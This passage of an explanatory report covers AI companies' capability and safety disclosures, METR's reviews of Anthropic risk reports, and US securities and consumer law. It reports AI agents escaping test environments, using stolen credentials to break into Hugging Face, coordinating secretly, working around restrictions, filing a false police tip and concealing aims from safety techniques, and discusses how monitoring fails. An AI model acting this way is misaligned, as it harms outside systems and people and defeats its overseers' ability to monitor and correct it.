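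The documents can also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, the public could use the model without being able to read its safety test results. Outside reviews take longer. METR's two reviews of the August Risk Report appeared on October 20 and November 5. By the time of the second review, the report's verdict on the July models was almost four months old. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 four days later.

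### Incidents that come out late or in pieces

An incident is an unplanned test of what a model can do, and is sometimes more realistic than any test in a system card. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

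More details came out in August. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that the agents had been communicating and working together before the attack, and METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published a detailed account late that month. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the first escapes to May and write that things were "much worse" than the first announcements implied. They are committed critics who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, so "much worse" needs some discounting. The added facts still matter, because secret cooperation among agents bears on whether a company's monitoring would catch the next break-in, while the break-in alone is evidence of hacking ability.

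On July 30, Anthropic said that its own models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic went further and called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that the company later backed away from this claim and that Amodei agreed the letter could have been handled better.

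Anthropic's own follow-up in September shows what was wrong with the letter. It described the models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope: the models kept to the exercises they had been given, worked alone, hid nothing and in some cases tried to stop. But Anthropic also edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still attacked while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The misconfiguration explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it went ahead when it had reason to think the target was real.

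How many incidents a company reports depends on where it looks. Anthropic's July announcement followed a review of about 141,000 records from cybersecurity testing. A much wider search covered 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The risk is better estimated by dividing by the number of runs in which a model had an open connection to misuse. Dividing by all 481 million transcripts would understate it, because in most of them the model presumably had no such connection.

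In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

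In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did no damage. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, its monitoring was weak, but if most of it passed afterwards, the company knew and was slow to disclose it. To tell which, outsiders need to know when the event happened, when the company noticed it, when it told the people affected and when it told the public.

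Weak monitoring is arguably the worse finding, because it casts doubt on every statement that a company has seen no other incidents.

### Whether the evidence supports the verdict

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has usually judged that the conclusion is probably right but the evidence offered does not establish it.

The February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found people's answers to such surveys poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which in a survey of only 20 people turned 19 "no" answers into a unanimous result. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the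 absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR's updated review still found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that this risk was very low but found several of the supporting arguments weak.

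The fullest example is the October 20 review by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). It covers the misalignment part of the August Risk Report, where Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

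Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the public version understated a weakness in the safeguards, whatever the reason for each cut.

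A reader who saw only "METR agrees that risk is low" would miss most of the reasoning behind it. Alignment and good monitoring may also keep the next model safe, if they are why current models are safe. But if the case for safety is that models can't yet do enough damage, it gets weaker with each release. That case also relies on capability tests, the part of the evidence METR says is getting harder to produce.

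Another reason for caution is that Anthropic calls unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely" while claiming only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each of its four supporting arguments. Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model a third of the time, and they miss for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it once in 81 cases on average. But if a model that can fool one check can fool them all, all four will miss it a third of the time.

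These reviews all concern Anthropic, mostly because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR criticize them. The reviews don't show that Anthropic's evidence is worse than its competitors', since a reviewer would find much less to criticize in a two-page report.

A common reporting format would make comparisons fairer. STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to describe how they graded a test, how they elicited the model's best performance, how people did on the same tasks, and how the results led to the company's conclusion. The last of these is often the weakest part of a system card. It would help if companies also stated in advance what result would change their conclusion.

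### Who gets to look inside

METR's terms have differed a good deal from one piece of work to the next, even with the same company.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, before release | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit, with METR approving the final version |
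| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Research acceleration, August to October | The private Risk Report, scores of unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with researchers | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The METR project with the best access was also the one where METR could publish the least of what it saw. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

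How far they should do so is disputed. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

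The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't send its supervisors home. The ties are also a weakness, but they would presumably make METR too lenient. That is a reason to be more careful with its agreement that risk is low, but not to doubt its criticisms.

METR is a small nonprofit, but a great deal of public knowledge about these companies now comes through it, and few other outsiders see as much. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. That September, METR's president, Painter (2026), told a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had actually observed.

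Employees see more than any evaluator, so what an evaluator learns depends partly on whether they feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

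The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

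Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could even be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an investigator the full picture. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Someone at OpenAI who gets a call from METR now has reason to say less, and METR may not know what it has missed. A company could reduce the problem by writing down, before an investigation starts, what its staff may tell the investigators, and by letting the investigators publish that document. (The legal protection of whistleblowers is a matter for the laws on frontier developers.)

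### What a company may reasonably withhold

Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model helped to plan a biological weapon would help anyone else who tried. Details of a software flaw are dangerous until someone fixes it. The case for protecting trade secrets is less obvious, but Anthropic defends it partly on safety grounds, saying its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

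Sharing secrets with an evaluator also has risks. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

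These reasons justify withholding recipes and methods much better than they justify withholding results. Knowing that a model completed 14 of 30 steps, or how many times it tried, is of little use to a terrorist. A company can usually publish the success rate, the margin of error and the conclusion while withholding the prompts and transcripts.

A company that redacts a report can show the full version to someone who is able to judge it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see whether they changed the overall impression the report gave. In the 2026 assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company could also give a regulator the full version on the day it publishes the redacted one, with a date on which the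 redactions expire unless the company renews them. If even that is too risky, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full document, which reveals nothing about the contents but would later prove that nobody had rewritten them.

By this standard, the sentence about the factor of 2 should have stayed in. "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor" contains no method that another lab could copy. A competitor might speed up its own work if it learned that Anthropic's research was going twice as fast, but it could already read in the public version that the speed-up was significant and below a factor of 2.

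## Using securities law

Investors are best placed to sue over a capability statement. Law firms will take their cases for a share of the winnings, and a fall in the share price gives them a loss that a court can measure. In the United States they have two main routes. Rule 10b-5, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, forbids fraud in almost anything a company tells investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers only the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public, but investors who sue under it don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The SEC can also bring cases, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the worst ones.

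### The six elements of a fraud claim

Under Rule 10b-5, an investor has to prove that a statement was materially false or misleading, that the speaker made it with scienter, that it was connected with a purchase or sale of securities, that the investor relied on it, and that it caused a loss. A claim over Meta's Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick would probably fail, but it is a useful example because Meta is a listed company and the main facts are public.

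The rating was real, but it belonged to a version of the model that people could not download. The rule covers literally true statements that leave out a fact the reader needs. Meta used the word "experimental", so its lawyers would argue that it left out nothing. An investor could answer that few readers would guess from that word that the model was different. The investor's claim might survive this step.

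A statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important, given everything else they know. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and gave Llama away, so a chatbot ranking would have changed few investors' views of its shares. For a start-up that sells only access to its model, the same ranking could easily be material.

Scienter means intent to deceive or a high degree of recklessness about the truth. Investors must set out facts in their first complaint that support a strong inference of scienter. In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Meta knew which version it had tested, but its partial disclosure makes an intent to deceive harder to infer. Investors normally can't demand a company's logs, drafts and emails until the judge has let the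 case go ahead, so to meet this standard they depend heavily on former employees, leaks and regulators' findings.

The connection with a securities trade is usually the easiest element to prove. A launch post or an interview can be enough if investors might be expected to act on it, whether or not the company is selling shares at the time. But the person suing must have bought or sold securities. Someone who held Meta shares throughout has no claim, even if they would have sold had they known the truth.

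Investors can also show reliance without having seen the company's statement if its shares are widely traded. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let them presume that the price of such shares reflects what the company has said in public. A pension fund that had never heard of the Arena could therefore claim that it relied on the rating by paying the market price. Investors in a private company have no such price, so each has to show what the company told them and that it influenced them.

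Finally, the investor has to show that the misstatement caused the loss. Suppose a share falls from $100 to $85 on the day a company admits that a score belonged to another model, while comparable shares fall by 5%. The admission can account for at most about $10 of the $15 drop. The correction about Llama came in April 2025, when news about tariffs was moving the whole US market by as much as 9.5% in a day, and nobody could have separated the effect of a chatbot ranking from those movements. So the Llama claim would probably fail on materiality and loss, even if a judge agreed that the statement was misleading.

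The same rule covers understatements. If a company makes its technology sound weaker than it is, people who sold their shares too cheaply can sue. If it hides a danger and its share price falls after the danger becomes public, people who bought shares before then can sue.

### Praise, opinion, silence and forecasts

Companies have several standard defenses, and each depends on the kind of statement they made. The simplest is that the statement was puffery, meaning praise that no reasonable investor would rely on. Courts dismiss claims over puffery, as an Ohio court did with Upstart's phrase "fairly magical thing".

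Securities law protects opinions more than statements of fact, but not completely. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still break the law if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads because the speaker left out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe the risk of catastrophe is low" would mislead investors if nobody had tested the model. Disagreement from one evaluator inside the company would not be enough to make it misleading, since investors know that experts often disagree.

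Phrases such as "we believe" sometimes help a company defend itself against a securities suit. In August 2025, a federal court in California dismissed a suit by GitLab investors, who alleged that the company had overstated what its AI software tools could do. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, report that GitLab's frequent use of "we believe", "we think" and "we feel" helped it because the court took these phrases as signs of optimism. The three are lawyers at Cooley, which advises technology companies, and they call the qualifiers "an effective defensive tool". The investors' evidence was also weak. Three former employees described gaps in performance, but none identified a feature that fell short or explained how it did. The qualifiers might have helped GitLab much less if the investors had produced a test log showing that a named feature failed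 half the time.

A company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued an infrastructure company for not telling them how a coming limit on sulfur in ship fuel would affect its oil-storage business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements prohibits half-truths but not pure silence, even when another rule requires the company to speak. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake is silent if he doesn't tell his parents about it, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

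Under this rule, an AI company that publishes nothing about whether its model can help with biological weapons has probably not defrauded anyone. It may have committed fraud if it writes that it tested the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities but leaves out the one test that went badly. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should publish less, which is the wrong incentive because outsiders already struggle to tell what it means when a company publishes nothing.

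Since 1995, a safe harbor has protected a listed company's forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, from private suits if the company labels them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew they were false. The safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings or private companies such as Anthropic, so Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast about AI writing "90 percent of the code" fell outside it. That made little practical difference, because the public couldn't buy Anthropic's shares and so couldn't lose money on them.

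Forecasts often contain claims about the present, which the safe harbor doesn't protect. In June 2024, Apple presented a more capable version of its assistant Siri, and the following March it postponed the main features. Shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that Apple had no working prototype when it made the announcement. A promise to ship a feature next year is a forecast, but people watching a demonstration will also infer that the feature already works in some form. If the allegation is true, that inference was wrong. The shareholders will probably find it harder to show how much of their loss came from Siri, because tariffs also sharply lowered Apple's share price in spring 2025.

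### When people were doing the AI's work

The SEC has mostly pursued companies whose AI barely existed. These cases are the crudest form of AI washing and need no new legal theory. *The First Real Test*, a review of the SEC's record by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, traces them back to older technology frauds. In one of those earlier cases, the truck maker Nikola paid $125 million over claims that included a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill.

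In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims it found false and misleading. Delphia had claimed that its AI could pick out companies and trends that were "about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC brought both cases under the Investment Advisers Act, and also faulted the firms for lacking proper procedures to catch such statements. The charge about procedures addresses carelessness, which investors can't normally sue over under Rule 10b-5.

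Presto Automation sold a system that takes orders at restaurant drive-throughs. The lawyer Mayme Donohue recounts that in January 2025 it settled SEC charges that it had made false and misleading statements about the product. The SEC found that Presto had at first presented another company's speech recognition as its own. Later it claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed a person's help. Presto was in poor financial shape by the time of the settlement, and the SEC imposed no penalty.

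Executives have also faced criminal charges. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day in prison over claims about software meant to detect fake views of advertisements. According to the SEC, Kubient told investors in its initial public offering that the software had prevented "approximately 300% more digital ad fraud" than rival products, when it had analyzed no actual data.

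The case against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate and raised more than $40 million for it, could settle the most law. He told investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases "without human intervention" and gave a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors and the SEC allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that workers at a call center in the Philippines placed the orders. They also allege that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and had staff handle investors' orders first so that the app would seem to work smoothly. If they can prove this, it is very strong evidence of scienter, because hiding the dashboard would not be an honest mistake.

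Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first over AI disclosures to move toward trial. The criminal court set a deadline of September 2026 for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. The SEC's civil suit has gone more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. A verdict would help show which claims count as fraud, because companies that settle without admitting anything leave no ruling. But a verdict on a claim of 93% when the true figure was zero may not help much with harder cases, such as a model that scores 41% on one harness and 30% on another.

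### Cruise and the meaning of "Level 4"

General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first public account left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and at the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

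Investors sued General Motors and Cruise for overstating how close Cruise's self-driving cars were to a working business. They challenged statements that described the cars as "fully autonomous", "fully driverless" or "truly driverless", and statements that the cars had reached "Level 4 autonomy". On March 28, 2025, a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims over phrases such as "fully driverless" but found that investors had adequately alleged that the Level 4 statements were false.

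"Level 4" has written criteria, although most people would think the two phrases mean the same thing. The criteria are part of a scale published by SAE, an engineers' association. Roughly, a Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits of place and weather, and brings itself to safety without expecting a person to take over. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, wrote in November 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Level 4 allows remote advice but not remote driving, so whether the cars met the criteria depends on what the remote staff were doing. The judge could not decide that from the complaint.

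Pao and colleagues conclude that technical language increases a company's legal risk, and they expect some companies to become vaguer as a result. They may be right about the reaction, but the decision is better read as showing that a claim of "Level 4" can be false, because the term has a definition. The lawsuit survived this early stage, but that doesn't mean the statement was false, and a company whose cars meet the standard can use its test records to prove that they do.

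AI developers make both kinds of statement. "World's most intelligent model" resembles "fully driverless", while "has not crossed our threshold for automating research" resembles "Level 4", because the company has defined the threshold in a published document. A benchmark score is more exact than either. If other courts follow the Michigan decision, investors will have a better chance with claims based on statements in system cards and safety frameworks than in launch posts, even though most of the exaggeration is in launch posts.

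The accident also left an official record. Cruise had to report crashes to federal safety regulators, and its report on this one omitted the dragging. In November 2024, it admitted having submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Reports like these give investors a benchmark for a company's public statements, because the company writes them under a legal duty and for a reader who can punish it. When the public account is rosier than the official one, the difference is evidence that someone knew better. Here the official report was no more honest than the public account, and the benchmark only became useful once regulators had the full video. (Which incidents AI developers must now report is a question for the laws on frontier developers.)

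Tesla did better than Cruise when its investors sued. They alleged that from 2019 to 2023 the company and Elon Musk misrepresented how safe and capable its driving software was and when it would be fully autonomous. On December 2, 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Pao and colleagues give two reasons for the ruling. Musk had claimed only that people drove more safely with the software's help, not that it drove more safely than people. Tesla had also warned that the technology was "highly complex" and constantly changing, and the court held that this weakened any inference that missed deadlines were fraudulent.

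The first reason is sound, and it shows again how much depends on the comparison in a statement. The second is more worrying for holding AI companies to account, because every AI company can truthfully write that its technology is complex and changes fast. If that is enough to explain a missed deadline, an executive can miss many deadlines with little legal risk.

### How many cases there are

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks these suits, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel. Pao and colleagues, who describe a "sustained wave", put the total for the first three quarters of 2025 at 14. That leaves about two for the last quarter, so new filings had stopped growing by the end of that year. AI-related suits make up well under a tenth of the little over 200 securities class actions that investors file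 in the United States each year.

The label "AI-related" is also broad. Pao and colleagues divide the suits into claims about AI a company didn't have, claims about AI that performed worse than advertised, and ordinary fraud claims involving an AI company. The last group has little to do with capability statements, so probably fewer than 16 of the 2025 suits were about what a model could do.

Courts have historically dismissed about half of all securities class actions. Nearly all the rest settle, and almost none reach a verdict. AI suits are too few and too recent to have a meaningful dismissal rate. Of the three decisions that Pao and colleagues chose as the most important of 2025, two dismissed the suit and one let part of it proceed.

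### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Section 11 reverses several of the rules that make a fraud claim difficult.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11, in an initial public offering |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Almost anything that could influence investors | The registration statement, as of the day it takes effect |
| Who can sue | Anyone who bought or sold the security | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |
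| Intent | The investor must prove scienter | Irrelevant for the company |
| Pure silence | Not enough | Enough, if the rules required disclosure |
| Reliance | The investor must show it, usually with the help of a presumption | Not normally required |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The company must disprove it |
| Safe harbor for forecasts | Available to listed companies | Not available |

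The company is liable for a material error in the registration statement even if it was an honest mistake, such as an engineer's miscount. *Omnicare* still governs opinions, since it was itself a Section 11 case. Courts can also protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, under an older doctrine that resembles the safe harbor.

Directors and underwriters (the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them) are liable too, unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation and had good reason to believe the document. This may be one of the more useful parts of the law, because it gives banks a financial reason to ask where a capability figure came from and to insist on seeing the records. Bercea reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each agreed to buy 200.9 million of Anthropic's shares. At $83 a share, that is about $16.7 billion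 each, the most that either could owe under Section 11. A bank's staff may not know which questions to ask about a harness, but they can hire people who do.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on October 26, 2026, and amended it three times in November. The statement took effect on November 18, and the shares began trading the next day. Section 11 liability now applies to the prospectus, the part of the statement that investors receive. Section 11 doesn't cover launch posts and system cards unless the company includes them in the filing, but Rule 10b-5 does.

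The coding figures in Anthropic's October filing are the clearest examples of capability statements that carry this liability. An investor challenging the 45-fold rise in code per engineer would not need to show that anyone at Anthropic knew the figure was misleading. It would be enough to show, for instance, that a few heavy users had produced most of the increase, that the filing implied the increase was general, and that the difference was material. Materiality would be the hardest to show, because investors care about revenue and may not care how Anthropic writes its code.

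Investors might care more than one would expect about how much Claude speeds up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that reading is right, this speedup is one of the most important facts about the company.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. It described its safeguards as "incomplete" and wrote that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Anthropic's lawyers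 presumably included "have been" to avoid misleading investors in this way.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Six days before the filing, METR had published doubts about Anthropic's monitoring, based partly on examples that were not made public. An investor could argue that "may decline" presents an existing problem as a future one. Anthropic could answer that it had called its safeguards incomplete and that METR's criticism was public. That answer would probably succeed unless the withheld examples turned out to be serious.

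Anthropic worded the sentence about existential risk even more carefully. It wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that this doesn't amount to a prediction that Anthropic's AI will end humanity. The sentence is nearly impossible to prove false, because plenty of people have raised such concerns. It also gives investors no estimate of how likely Anthropic thinks the catastrophe is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down quite a lot, and the sentence does look mild next to that estimate. But Amodei's estimate is public, so an investor would struggle to show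 that the company hid it.

Anthropic's IPO filing also described the four models that accessed outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) calls these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had announced the break-ins in July. The filing did add details, including that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. The value of that finding depends on how hard Anthropic looked.

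News reports up to early December 2026 showed no investor suit over the offering, and the share price largely explains why. Section 11 damages are measured from the price the investor paid, up to the offering price, which was $83. On November 24 the shares closed at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). An investor who bought at the first trade price of $111.50 and sold at that close lost $29.59 a share, but could recover at most $1.09 under Section 11. For all 980 million shares, that comes to about $1.07 billion. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune, so investors who still held them had no loss to claim.

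Investors have one year to sue over a misstatement in the prospectus, counted from when they discovered it or should have, and at most three years from the offering. If the shares fall below $83 in 2028 because a figure in the prospectus turns out to be wrong, investors could still sue.

Many of those investors may be unable to use Section 11, however, because they have to trace their shares to the offering. Bercea reports that employees and other insiders could sell up to 315 million existing shares on the first day of trading. If they sold all of them, about a quarter of the shares on the market would have come from outside the offering. Someone who buys on the exchange usually can't tell whether their shares came from the offering, and courts have refused to accept a high probability as proof. Funds and individuals who received shares directly at $83 can trace theirs.

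### What investor suits leave out

The woman under the Cruise taxi could sue over her injuries, but she could not have used any of these rules, because securities law compensates people for losses on shares and she had not bought any. If an AI company understates a danger and strangers are harmed as a result, these rules may compensate its investors but not the strangers.

Even investors recover only if the share price falls when the truth comes out, and news of a dangerous ability doesn't always lower the price. Many customers want a model that can break into well-defended networks, so if a company hides that ability and a leak reveals it, the shares may rise. People who bought earlier would then have made money, and only those who sold before the leak would have a complaint. News of faster research could also raise the price. Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the pace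 of its research, while privately thinking it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. The difference matters a great deal to people who worry about how fast AI is improving, but shareholders would probably see the faster pace as good news.

Settlements also mostly move money between investors. The company's current shareholders bear much of the cost, and they may be the same pension funds that receive the money. The executives who made the statement often pay nothing unless the SEC or prosecutors pursue them, as they did Saniger. Shareholders can't easily vote such executives out at Anthropic either, because the seven co-founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes.

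The warnings are also long. According to Mills, Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. At 240 words a minute, Anthropic's section would take almost five hours to read. A company has good reasons to write this much, because investors can't easily accuse it of hiding a risk it mentioned, and the Tesla decision shows that even general warnings can help. But it has little reason to tell readers which risks are likely. An investor who reads that competition, computing costs, a feud with the Pentagon and human extinction could all hurt the business still doesn't know how to rank them.

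The long list of risks does have some value, because in it Anthropic had to state, under threat of liability, that its models can help with weapons and that people have circumvented its safeguards. Critics, regulators and customers can all quote those statements. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The law therefore both encourages and discourages candor about danger, which protects a company from claims by its shareholders but gives evidence to anyone its products injure.

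Chakravorti mainly objects that the prospectus treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He finds that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects, so the idea fits its legal form. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so other people harmed by its products could not sue under that law.

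## Using consumer protection and advertising law

Consumer protection law can help customers who pay for a model that works half as well as advertised, while securities law protects only investors. A company can also break consumer protection law more easily, since an honest mistake can be enough, and a regulator can act before anyone has lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer in the United States. The states have similar laws, and Florida and California used theirs against OpenAI in 2026.

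### What the FTC has to show

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect "the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product. When a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Meta's word "experimental" beside its Arena rating might therefore have been enough to keep machine-learning researchers from being misled, but not people choosing a chatbot.

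Ambiguity is the seller's problem. Under the 1983 statement, a claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Suppose 70% of readers take "expert-level reasoning" to mean high benchmark scores, and 30% take it to mean that they can rely on the answers as they would on an expert's. If the second meaning is false, the company can't escape by pointing to the first. That makes it harder to fall back on a narrow technical meaning, as LaCroix and colleagues say AI companies can do. (Puffery is still a defense here, as it is in securities law.)

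The FTC doesn't have to prove scienter. It doesn't have to prove actual injury either, according to an outline of advertising law published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers. Nor does it have to show what caused a loss. Investors suing over Meta's rating would have had to show that, which is one reason their suit would probably have failed.

A second rule, called substantiation, requires companies to have evidence that gives them a reasonable basis for their claims "before they are disseminated", as the FTC put it in another policy statement. Suppose a company advertises a model as 95% accurate without testing it, and a test a month later gives 96%. The claim was true, and no investor could sue over it, but the company broke the rule when it published the claim. The FTC has sometimes chosen to consider evidence gathered after a claim, but a company can't count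 on that.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. A company that writes "tests show" must have those tests, and a claim about medical advice needs better support than one about writing birthday cards because bad medical advice does more harm. This evidence requirement suits AI well because the FTC, unlike an investor, can demand a company's logs before a case goes to court, and making a claim without evidence is itself a violation.

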